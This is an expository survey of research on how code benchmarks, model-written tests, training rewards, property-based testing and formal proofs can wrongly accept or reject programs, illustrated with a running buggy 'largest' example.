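To find wrong expected outputs, benchmark makers can run several independently written solutions. If the solutions agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference is more likely to be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recommends this check after an audit of its own graders found 28 defects, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Agreement doesn't prove the solutions are right, because programs written by the same model, or by people who misread the same sentence, can share a mistake.

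For problems with several right answers, a checker can replace the stored output. Gao and colleagues wrote one for a problem that asks for a list of numbers with the smallest possible sum. It accepts any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies the problem's constraints and has the same sum as the reference's. The checker still relies on the reference for the smallest sum, so it would reject a better answer that the reference had missed.

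Benchmark designers can fix an unstated requirement by changing either the tests or the task description. *Multi-step SWE* tests programs only through the interface that the task specifies, such as a command line or a file format, so an agent can name its internal functions as it likes. Zhang and colleagues kept the tests and added the missing requirement to the description, without giving away the solution. Only 184 of their 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit, and they removed the tasks whose repairs failed.

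Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards should publish their audit results, the hidden requirements their tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. If a strengthened benchmark published each rejected program with the test it failed, outsiders could check whether the program or the test was wrong.

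## Tests that models write, see or are trained on

In the benchmarks described so far, the grader holds the tests and the model only writes the program. In everyday use, a coding agent also writes its own tests to decide whether it has finished, and a prompt often includes a few tests as examples. Developers also train models by rewarding programs that pass tests. Most of the evidence on model-written tests comes from whole projects, while the experiment on visible tests used single functions. The training studies cover competition programs and whole projects.

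### Valid tests that miss many faults

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave agents written specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. The specifications had a median length of about 5,600 words, and the agents never saw the programs. The researchers ran each suite on a reference version of the program and on about 74 mutants, each of which breaks one requirement. Separately, the same models wrote the programs themselves from the same specifications. These are the averages, in per cent:

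| Model | Tests that the reference program passes | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1 | 55.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 50.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 37.7 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1 | 28.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 19.3 | 65.4 |

Across the six models, 88% of the tests were valid and the models' programs passed 82% of the reference tests, but even the best suites failed to detect 44.5% of the mutants. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify.

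The last two columns are not directly comparable, though. A program that passes 82% of the reference tests would still fail about 120 in a suite of the median size, 679, so many of these programs had plenty wrong with them. But the mutants are deliberately hard to catch, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. Deleting a random half of the reference tests would therefore lower the mutation score from 100% to about 60%.

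The same arithmetic suggests that the models had different problems. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suite has. A random fifth of the reference tests would kill between 24% and 42% of the mutants, so Sol's 37.7% is about what to expect from a suite of that size. Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suite has, so its tests must often have duplicated each other or missed the requirements that mattered.

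One of the programs, ast-grep, searches code for patterns and accepts several files at once. One mutant ignores the second file. Opus caught it with a test that used two files, while Sol tested the command with only one file and missed it. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong shell. Opus's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

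When Sol could run the reference program to look up any output, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Uncertainty about the correct outputs therefore doesn't explain the low scores. Raising Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest had a larger effect, increasing its score from 31.3% to 46.5%. The combined suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini killed 59% of all mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone, so the three models missed many of the same faults.

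Agents would probably do worse in practice. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Sol killed 25.5% of the mutants when working from the researchers' specification and 4.0% when working from the documentation. The mutation scores also exclude every test that the reference program fails, and someone building new software has no reference program to identify those tests.

### Agents that trust their own tests

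Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied how agents use their own tests during longer work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent works on the code as the previous conversation left it. The agent submits its work when it believes it has finished. Hidden tests then grade the work, but the agent never learns the result.

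The ten agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures came after a passing run, about 61% of all submissions must have followed one, and the rest failed about 9% of the time. Submissions were therefore only slightly less likely to fail after a passing run. Agents may have tested more thoroughly when a request was hard, which would hide some of the benefit of testing.

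Some of these failures were probably false rejections. Language models examined 4,787 failed requests, including some where the agent broke an earlier feature, and attributed 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

An unnoticed mistake also makes later work harder. For the three models compared in this way, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' own code. The headline result is that agents completed 95% of single requests but only 51% of chains. This is weaker evidence for the effect, because independent errors at a rate of 5% would leave only 36% of chains of 20 requests without a failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The completion rate was higher than 36% because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes by the end of a chain. Telling agents that verification had failed and giving them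 one chance to repair the work raised the completion rate for chains to 59%.

Cuadron and Gupta tested the agents' test-writing directly by having four models write test suites from a specification alone. They ran the suites on the developers' correct program and on wrong programs for the same request. The wrong programs came from the few projects where the model itself had produced one.

| Model | Suites that accept the correct program | Suites that reject a wrong program | Projects with a wrong program |
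|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Fable 5's suites accepted 87% of the wrong programs but only 56% of the correct ones, so passing them would be evidence that a program is wrong. A model that misreads the specification may make the same mistake in its program and its tests. However, the wrong programs come from very few projects, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6's 50.8% runs from 23% to 78%. The figures for correct programs are more reliable because they come from many more projects.

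These low acceptance rates are compatible with the high share of valid tests in TestSuiteBench. If 94.4% of a model's tests are valid and errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests accepts a correct program only 32% of the time. In BOBA-Bench, between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run, which may account for some of the rejections.

Models still had trouble writing good tests when they could see the finished program. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 pairs of programs, one wrong and one correct, written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers judged one program at a time and could write and run tests. Depending on the reviewer, the wrong program failed its tests and the correct one passed in only 2% to 13% of pairs. This measure is stricter than either percentage in the table above because the tests must give the right result for both programs in a pair.

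### Tests written from faulty code

A model that reads a program before writing tests for it can copy the program's mistakes into the tests. Suppose it reads a function `largest`, whose loop never reaches the last element, and works out the expected output for `[1, 2, 3]` by following the code. It would then write `assert largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2`, which the faulty program passes and every correct program fails.

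Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how much faulty code affects the tests that 11 models write, mostly for single functions. The models received a task description with either a correct or a wrong program. A test counted as accurate if the benchmark's correct program passed it. On 85 HumanEval tasks, accuracy was 80.4% when the models had seen correct code and 57.1% when they had seen wrong code. The share of bugs the tests detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%.

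The lower accuracy doesn't prove that the tests agreed with the bugs, since a model could also write an incorrect test that both programs fail. But tests do sometimes copy bugs. In the Java example from Zhao and colleagues, a model's test required the faulty method's wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues also used 41 bugs from real projects. Models that had seen the correct code detected 13.5% of them on average, compared with 7.1% for models that had seen the faulty code. That is about 5.5 bugs versus 3, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the results for single functions. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

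Tests generated from working code can still catch later changes that break it, but when the code is new, its mistakes are more likely to end up in the tests as expected outputs. Adding a description of the task raised the number of bugs detected by 34% in relative terms, because the model could derive the expected output from the description rather than from the code alone.

It is less clear whether models are more easily misled by their own code than by other code. Huang and colleagues found that models were misled less often by their own. In BOBA-Bench, however, the three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs and only 37% to 52% of other models'. The tasks differ, since Huang and colleagues measured the tests and BOBA-Bench measured a verdict on the program.

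### Stronger tests in the prompt

Liu and colleagues, who made HumanEval+, showed that a few well-chosen tests catch most of the false passes that hundreds of tests catch. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) checked whether such tests are also the best examples to show a model. They used 180 single-function tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

For each task, they collected wrong programs and divided them into two groups. They used the first group to choose one set of three tests that caught many faults and another that caught few, and they also drew three tests at random. On the second group, the strong tests caught 92.3% of the wrong programs, the weak tests 62.0% and the random tests 91.3%. Five models then wrote one program for each kind of prompt, and the researchers graded it on inputs that had played no part in the selection. These are the pass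 rates, in per cent:

| Model | No tests in the prompt | Weak tests | Random tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.1 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 61.1 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 66.1 |

Three strong tests raised the pass rate by 3.9 to 6.7 points compared with no tests, and weak tests raised it by about as much. The difference between strong and weak tests ranged from −0.6 to +1.1 points, and all five confidence intervals include zero. For some models, the intervals also include an advantage of up to 5 points for strong tests, so test strength may still matter. The random tests add little to the comparison because they were almost as strong as the chosen ones.

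A test can expose a fault without helping a model avoid it. The input `[1, 2, 3]` exposes the error in `largest`, but giving a model the expected answer, 3, adds no useful information if the model already interprets "maximum" correctly. In that case, stopping the loop too early is a coding error rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

The models did use the examples. When Liang and colleagues replaced the expected outputs with wrong ones, Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate on HumanEval+ fell from 94.3% to 64.3%. On MBPP+, showing the inputs with their correct outputs, rather than the inputs alone, raised all five models' pass rates by 3.5 to 7.5 points. MBPP's short descriptions often leave details open, so the outputs probably supplied missing information.

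Another experiment tested whether models can infer a rule from examples alone. One prompt asked for a function that removes duplicates from a list, without stating the order of the result. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, one version of the prompt gave the output `[3, 1, 2]`, which keeps the original order, and another gave `[1, 2, 3]`, which sorts the numbers. A model succeeded only if the program it wrote for each version followed that version's rule on new inputs. The experiment used 120 such pairs, covering 20 kinds of ambiguity.

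Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 65.8% of the pairs and Qwen3.6-27B on 60.6%, although both succeeded on every pair when the prompt stated the rule in words. The other three models succeeded on between 11% and 24%. Qwen3.8-27B followed the first rule 95.6% of the time and the second 70.3%. The first was usually the rule it chose without any examples, so the models were less likely to follow examples that contradicted the rule they chose by default.

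This suggests that docstring examples are mainly useful for clarifying the task, and that choosing them to catch bugs adds little. A description should also state any unusual rule in words. HumanEval's `remove_duplicates` deletes every copy of a repeated number but relies on its example to show this, so a model may fail the task even if it can write the function. Strong tests are more useful when hidden, because models sometimes fit the visible examples instead of solving the task.

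The experiment tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off the reasoning mode in the three that had one. All but four of the 1,236 wrong programs in the second group were mutants. The models also couldn't run the tests and revise their programs. Stronger tests could make a much bigger difference for an agent that can. They did in the repair experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi, where tests based on the full specification led to many more correct programs.

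### False passes as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task, tests grade them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each program's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a model writes eight programs. Three are correct and pass, one is wrong but passes, and four are wrong and fail. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.5. With perfect grading, it would be 3/8, or 0.375.

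| Programs | Number | Reward minus average, as graded | Reward minus average, with perfect grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Wrong but passing | 1 | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| Wrong and failing | 4 | −0.5 | −0.375 |

Training makes programs with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. GRPO usually divides the values by the rewards' standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. The false pass has the same positive value as the three correct programs, so training makes it more likely when it should make it less likely. If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

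Some gaps in graders are easy to fix before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ran 100 wrong programs through a grader that accepted any program printing the expected answer, and 55 passed. Checking the returned value instead reduced the number that passed to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero, though this result covers only those 100 programs.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of CodeContests, the competition dataset introduced with AlphaCode, before training models on it. A language model wrote programs that generate inputs, and human contestants' solutions supplied the expected outputs. At least two solutions had to agree on every output. The researchers then examined a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which had received new tests.

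| Measured on the 257 problems | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false-pass rate | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Median false-pass rate | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Problems with a false-pass rate above 20% | 43 | 8 |
| Mean share of correct programs that pass | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The low median shows that a minority of problems with very weak tests caused most of the false passes. These rates come from wrong programs written by human contestants, so the rate for a model in training could be different.

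The added tests also rejected about a tenth of the programs labelled correct. The original tests had accepted nearly all of these programs because the researchers had already removed any that failed. Some of the rejected programs were mislabelled. On one problem, the new tests rejected three programs labelled correct, along with 26 wrong ones that had passed the original tests, and a manual check confirmed that the three labels were wrong. But on 20 problems, more than half of the programs labelled correct failed. Tests that break a problem's rules or take too long can cause failures on this scale.

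Rejecting correct programs can cancel out the benefit of catching more wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues, who audited the SWE-Gym training tasks, cite work showing that when grading errors are random, learning depends on the gap between the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that pass. If all the labels had been right, the added tests would have narrowed this gap from about 92 to 88 percentage points. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed new tests that too many correct programs failed. They also dropped a problem if more than 5% of its wrong programs still passed or if it lost more than a quarter of its correct ones.

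Even after this filtering, there is little sign that training with the added tests produced better models. On LiveCodeBench, three models trained with the extra correctness tests scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower than the same models trained without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study mainly aimed to make programs faster, and its training used only problems that passed the filtering, whose original tests may have been better than average.

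Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on whole projects. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 512 audited SWE-Gym tasks, then repeated the training with 493 extra tests for 143 of those tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false passes and lowered the model's rewards on the 143 tasks by 13 points. But in the two runs compared, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them.

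The model's average score stayed at 62.6% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and rose from 56.2% to 57.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. This doesn't show that false passes in training are harmless, because three quarters of them remained in the training data. The benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they can't show whether the model wrote fewer of them.

Replacing or repairing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes had a clearer effect. Training on audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro compared with training on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. One original task asked for a warning about an outdated feature in the data library pandas but didn't specify the wording, and the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every program added a warning. The two that passed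 had reproduced the developers' sentence, so training rewarded the model for wording it couldn't have inferred from the task. Four others failed only because they worded the warning differently.

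## Properties and proofs in place of examples

An example test fixes the correct output for one input. A property is a condition that must hold for every permitted input, so a tester can check it without knowing the correct output in advance. Two properties describe the job of `largest`, the constructed function whose loop never reads the last element:

- Membership: the result is in the list.
- Upper bound: no element of the list exceeds the result.

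The faulty function always has the membership property, because it only assigns elements of the list to `best`, but it breaks the upper bound on `[1, 2, 3]`, where it returns 2. The faulty program that starts its maximum at 0 always satisfies the upper bound, but for `[-5, -2]` it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Checking only one of the properties would therefore let a wrong program pass.

Together, the two properties determine the answer, since an element that no other element exceeds is the maximum. Both apply only to non-empty lists. The check must also use an untouched copy of the list, because otherwise a program could overwrite the list with a single 0, return 0 and satisfy both properties.

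### Random inputs and a stated property

Property-based testing checks such conditions on many generated inputs. As Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, the user specifies what inputs the program may receive and writes the property as a unit test, and the framework searches for an input that breaks it. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this purpose, the test for `largest` could look like this:

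```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_largest(lst):
    result = largest(list(lst))
    assert result in lst
    assert all(x <= result for x in lst)
```

The first line asks for lists of whole numbers with at least one element. A random failing list is often long and hard to read, so the framework shrinks it. It tries simpler versions and keeps each one that still fails. The search might go like this:

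| Input | `largest` returns | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[12, -7, 40, 3, 88]` | 40 | broken | try a shorter list |
| `[12, -7, 40, 3]` | 40 | holds | go back, remove other elements |
| `[3, 88]` | 3 | broken | try smaller numbers |
| `[0, 1]` | 0 | broken | try to simplify further |
| `[0, 0]` | 0 | holds | report `[0, 1]` |

A programmer who sees that `largest([0, 1])` returns 0 can find the fault quickly.

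A property-based test needs no reference solution, so it can't inherit wrong expected outputs from one. It also works for problems with several right answers, because it accepts any output with the required properties. But it checks only a sample of inputs, so it can miss rare failures. Testing with random inputs but no stated property is even weaker, because it mainly reveals crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break a program's implicit rules, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

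Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, compared property-based tests written by a language model with example tests. Each kind detected 68.75% of the bugs, and both together detected 81.25%. These percentages correspond to 11 and 13 bugs out of 16. If there were 16, each kind found two bugs that the other missed, and neither found the remaining three. The experiment gives no reason to prefer one kind, and such small differences are weak evidence for combining them.

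In a larger study, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten established programs, including compilers and databases, using two tools in which a model writes both the property and the input generator. They filed 180 bug reports. Of the 136 that didn't duplicate an earlier report, maintainers have confirmed 65 and fixed 23. Model-written properties can therefore expose real faults in mature programs, but the 71 unconfirmed reports may include false alarms.

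### A proof for every list

Formal verification replaces the sample of test inputs with a proof that covers all permitted inputs. Someone first writes a specification in a formal language, usually with a precondition that inputs must meet and a postcondition that the result must meet. For `largest`, the precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postcondition is that the result is in the list and no element is greater than it. A computer then checks a proof that the program meets the specification. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes more of the steps.

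A loop can run any number of times, so the proof can't follow each pass separately. It uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. For a list of *n* elements, a suitable invariant is that `best` is the largest of the first *i* elements, where *i* is the index the loop will read next. The proof for a list of two or more elements goes like this:

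| Stage | What the proof has to show | Correct loop | Buggy loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, *i* = 1 | `best` is the largest of the first element alone | true | true |
| Each pass | after comparing `lst[i]` with `best` and keeping the larger, `best` is the largest of the first *i* + 1 | true | true |
| End | `best` is the largest of all *n* | true, because *i* = *n* | unproved, because *i* = *n* − 1 |

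When the buggy loop ends, the invariant covers every element except the last. The verifier still has to show that the last element does not exceed `best`, and nothing in the program implies this. It can prove that `best` is in the list but not that `best` is an upper bound, so it rejects the function even if nobody has thought to test a list that ends with its maximum.

A failed proof doesn't show that a program is wrong, because the invariant may be too weak or the prover may have failed to find a valid proof. With the weaker invariant "`best` is in the list", the proof would fail for the correct loop too.

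### Benchmarks that ask for a proof

*CLEVER* (2025) adapts 161 of HumanEval's 164 tasks to Lean. The model first turns each task's description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference specification it did not see while writing, so it cannot choose one that is easy to satisfy. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, with a ten-minute limit, the best systems completed both stages for one task.

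Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the benchmark to three agents that could search Lean's libraries and respond to its error messages. They found 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's makers accepted every finding. The scores depend heavily on which specifications count:

| What the agent achieved | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
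|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, by CLEVER's own rule | 59 of 161 | 56 of 161 | 35 of 161 |
| Program proved against a sound reference specification | 70 of 78 | 72 of 78 | 53 of 78 |
| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification | 151 of 157 | 142 of 157 | 118 of 157 |

The middle row is the strongest evidence that agents can now prove short functions correct. The last row depends partly on the agents' own judgement of which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's. Claude had an extra run for the first row. The increase from one task to 59 reflects better tools and more time as well as better models.

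CLEVER's rule understates the agents' ability because a model can write a defensible specification that isn't equivalent to the reference. For 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the description allowed other readings, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference. Four more tasks were infeasible, including one that involves the Collatz sequence and depends on a conjecture that was open at the time of the audit.

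*VERINA* (2025), another benchmark in Lean, also has separate tasks for writing a program, a specification or a proof. It doesn't require a proof that two specifications are equivalent. According to Sosso and colleagues, a model tries to settle the question with a proof but rarely succeeds, and the benchmark otherwise relies on tests. In their preliminary experiments on proof writing, agents built on Claude Code did best on the sound parts of both benchmarks, and the strongest agents found errors in both.

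Scores are much lower on harder problems. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 687 problems from VeriContest, a benchmark of verified Rust programs. The system succeeded end to end in 535 of 6,870 attempts, or 7.8%. The best earlier score they cite is 5.5%, by GPT-5.5, though the two systems had different budgets.

In principle, researchers could also use proofs to count false passes, by identifying programs that pass their tests but cannot meet the specification. Counting failed proofs isn't enough, because many failures come from the proof search rather than the program. Sosso and colleagues did trace seven failures, on five tasks, to Claude's programs. In some, the program capped its number of steps too low for certain inputs. Such a program passes any test suite whose inputs stay below the cap.

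### Proofs of the wrong statement

In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argues that proof writing suits language models because invented steps do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. But a checker can't verify that the specification describes what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this their main objection to having a model write the specification and the proof without review. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the evidence from generated code supports their objection.

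A small change can make a false statement provable. In one example, a model had to formalise the incorrect step from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51, where the right answer is 45. It restricted *x* to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and any conclusion follows from it.

A missing postcondition has a similar effect. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its 1,640 HumanEval programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved that they would finish and would not read past the end of a list, among other things, but not that their results were right. Without a postcondition, it would also accept the buggy loop in `largest`, because a loop that stops early still finishes and stays within the list.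 The model was following its prompt, whose example had no postcondition either, so the result shows that the 99.1% acceptance rate doesn't measure correctness, but not whether the model can write good specifications.

Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, and its programs also have to pass the visible examples. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs for a Rust version of MBPP and 14.8% of those for VeriContest failed the hidden tests. If the verifier, the translation and the tests are correct, these specifications must have allowed wrong outputs. Some of the failures may be false rejections, so these percentages are not exact rates of specification error.

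Specifications can also copy a program's mistakes, as tests written from faulty code do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications from both the requirement and an incorrect program. They produced a syntactically correct specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Wrong programs passed verification less often, but when one did, the specification had more often copied the program's mistake than merely been too weak. For `largest`, such a specification could require that no element before the last exceeds the result. The buggy loop would then provably satisfy the specification for every list of two or more elements.

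People make specification errors too. Of the 80 flawed reference specifications in CLEVER, 48 expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. The most common error, found in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification might say "the list is not empty and the result is in it" instead of "if the list is not empty, the result is in it". The version with "and" is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it for all lists.

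Claude proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's reference specifications, but 34 of these proofs used a flawed specification. Some of those 34 programs may still be correct, because a specification that is too weak accepts correct programs as well as wrong ones.

### How to test a specification

A specification needs examples of its own, including wrong outputs that it should reject. For the input `[1, 2, 3]`, the possible specifications of `largest` give these verdicts:

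| Postcondition | Output 3 | Output 2 | Output 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership only | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Upper bound only | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Both | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| The result is not negative | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Only the combination gives the right verdict in all three columns. The last row resembles a faulty specification that Vempaty and colleagues use as an illustration. Their specification mentions a function called `MaxCorrect` but accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]` passes verification. VeriContest checks for such gaps by turning the postcondition into code and running it on right and wrong outputs.

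*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea in Dafny, on 110 programs. In a search task, one postcondition was too weak and allowed results below −1. Another was too strong and required the index of the first match, though the description allowed any match. Dafny accepted the program in both cases, and only the tests revealed the errors. Four of the 110 programs had a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after receiving the failed tests.

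When the check requires a proof, a failure is harder to interpret. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove in Rocq that test cases satisfied specifications written by people. It proved the first test case 75.6% of the time, and did much worse when it had to prove the whole test suite. Some of its failures were on specifications already known to be correct, and came from mistakes in the proofs.

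Tests of a specification can miss errors too. An earlier study used property-based testing on CLEVER's specifications and flagged 18 tasks, compared with the 80 flawed references in the later audit. Sosso and colleagues found that attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references, while comparing each reference with an independently written specification exposed most of them. When the two were not equivalent, the agent had to explain which one was wrong, or why both were reasonable.

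Proofs of equivalence can also mislead, because two specifications may share an error. CLEVER's rule also treats any two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend also requiring a program that provably meets each specification, which would rule out such cases.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

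Proofs about existing software used to be rare because they took so much expert work. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Experts spent years specifying everything the kernel should do and proving that its code does it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

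Fuzz tests are small programs that pass random data to a library to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from such tests and turned the expected outcome of each into a formal property. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq checked them, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs guarantee that 239 of these test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

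The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. It covers only the parts of a library that the test program uses. A program covered by it can still give wrong answers unless an assertion checks them. For example, a version of `largest` that skips the last element would satisfy a no-crash property for every non-empty list. Claude patched bugs along the way, so some proofs apply to repaired code rather than to the version people were using.

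Proving properties of the compiled code avoids the risk that a model's translation of a program into a formal language doesn't match the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to describe how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

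Software outside the proof can still fail. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes a compression library verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte restores the original. A pair of functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't prove that the library makes data smaller. An agent then ran more than 105 million fuzzing trials and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

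The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a disagreement between two ways of evaluating code in Lean. One led to a proof that a piece of text was empty and the other to a proof that it was not, and Lean would accept a proof of anything from that contradiction. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it.
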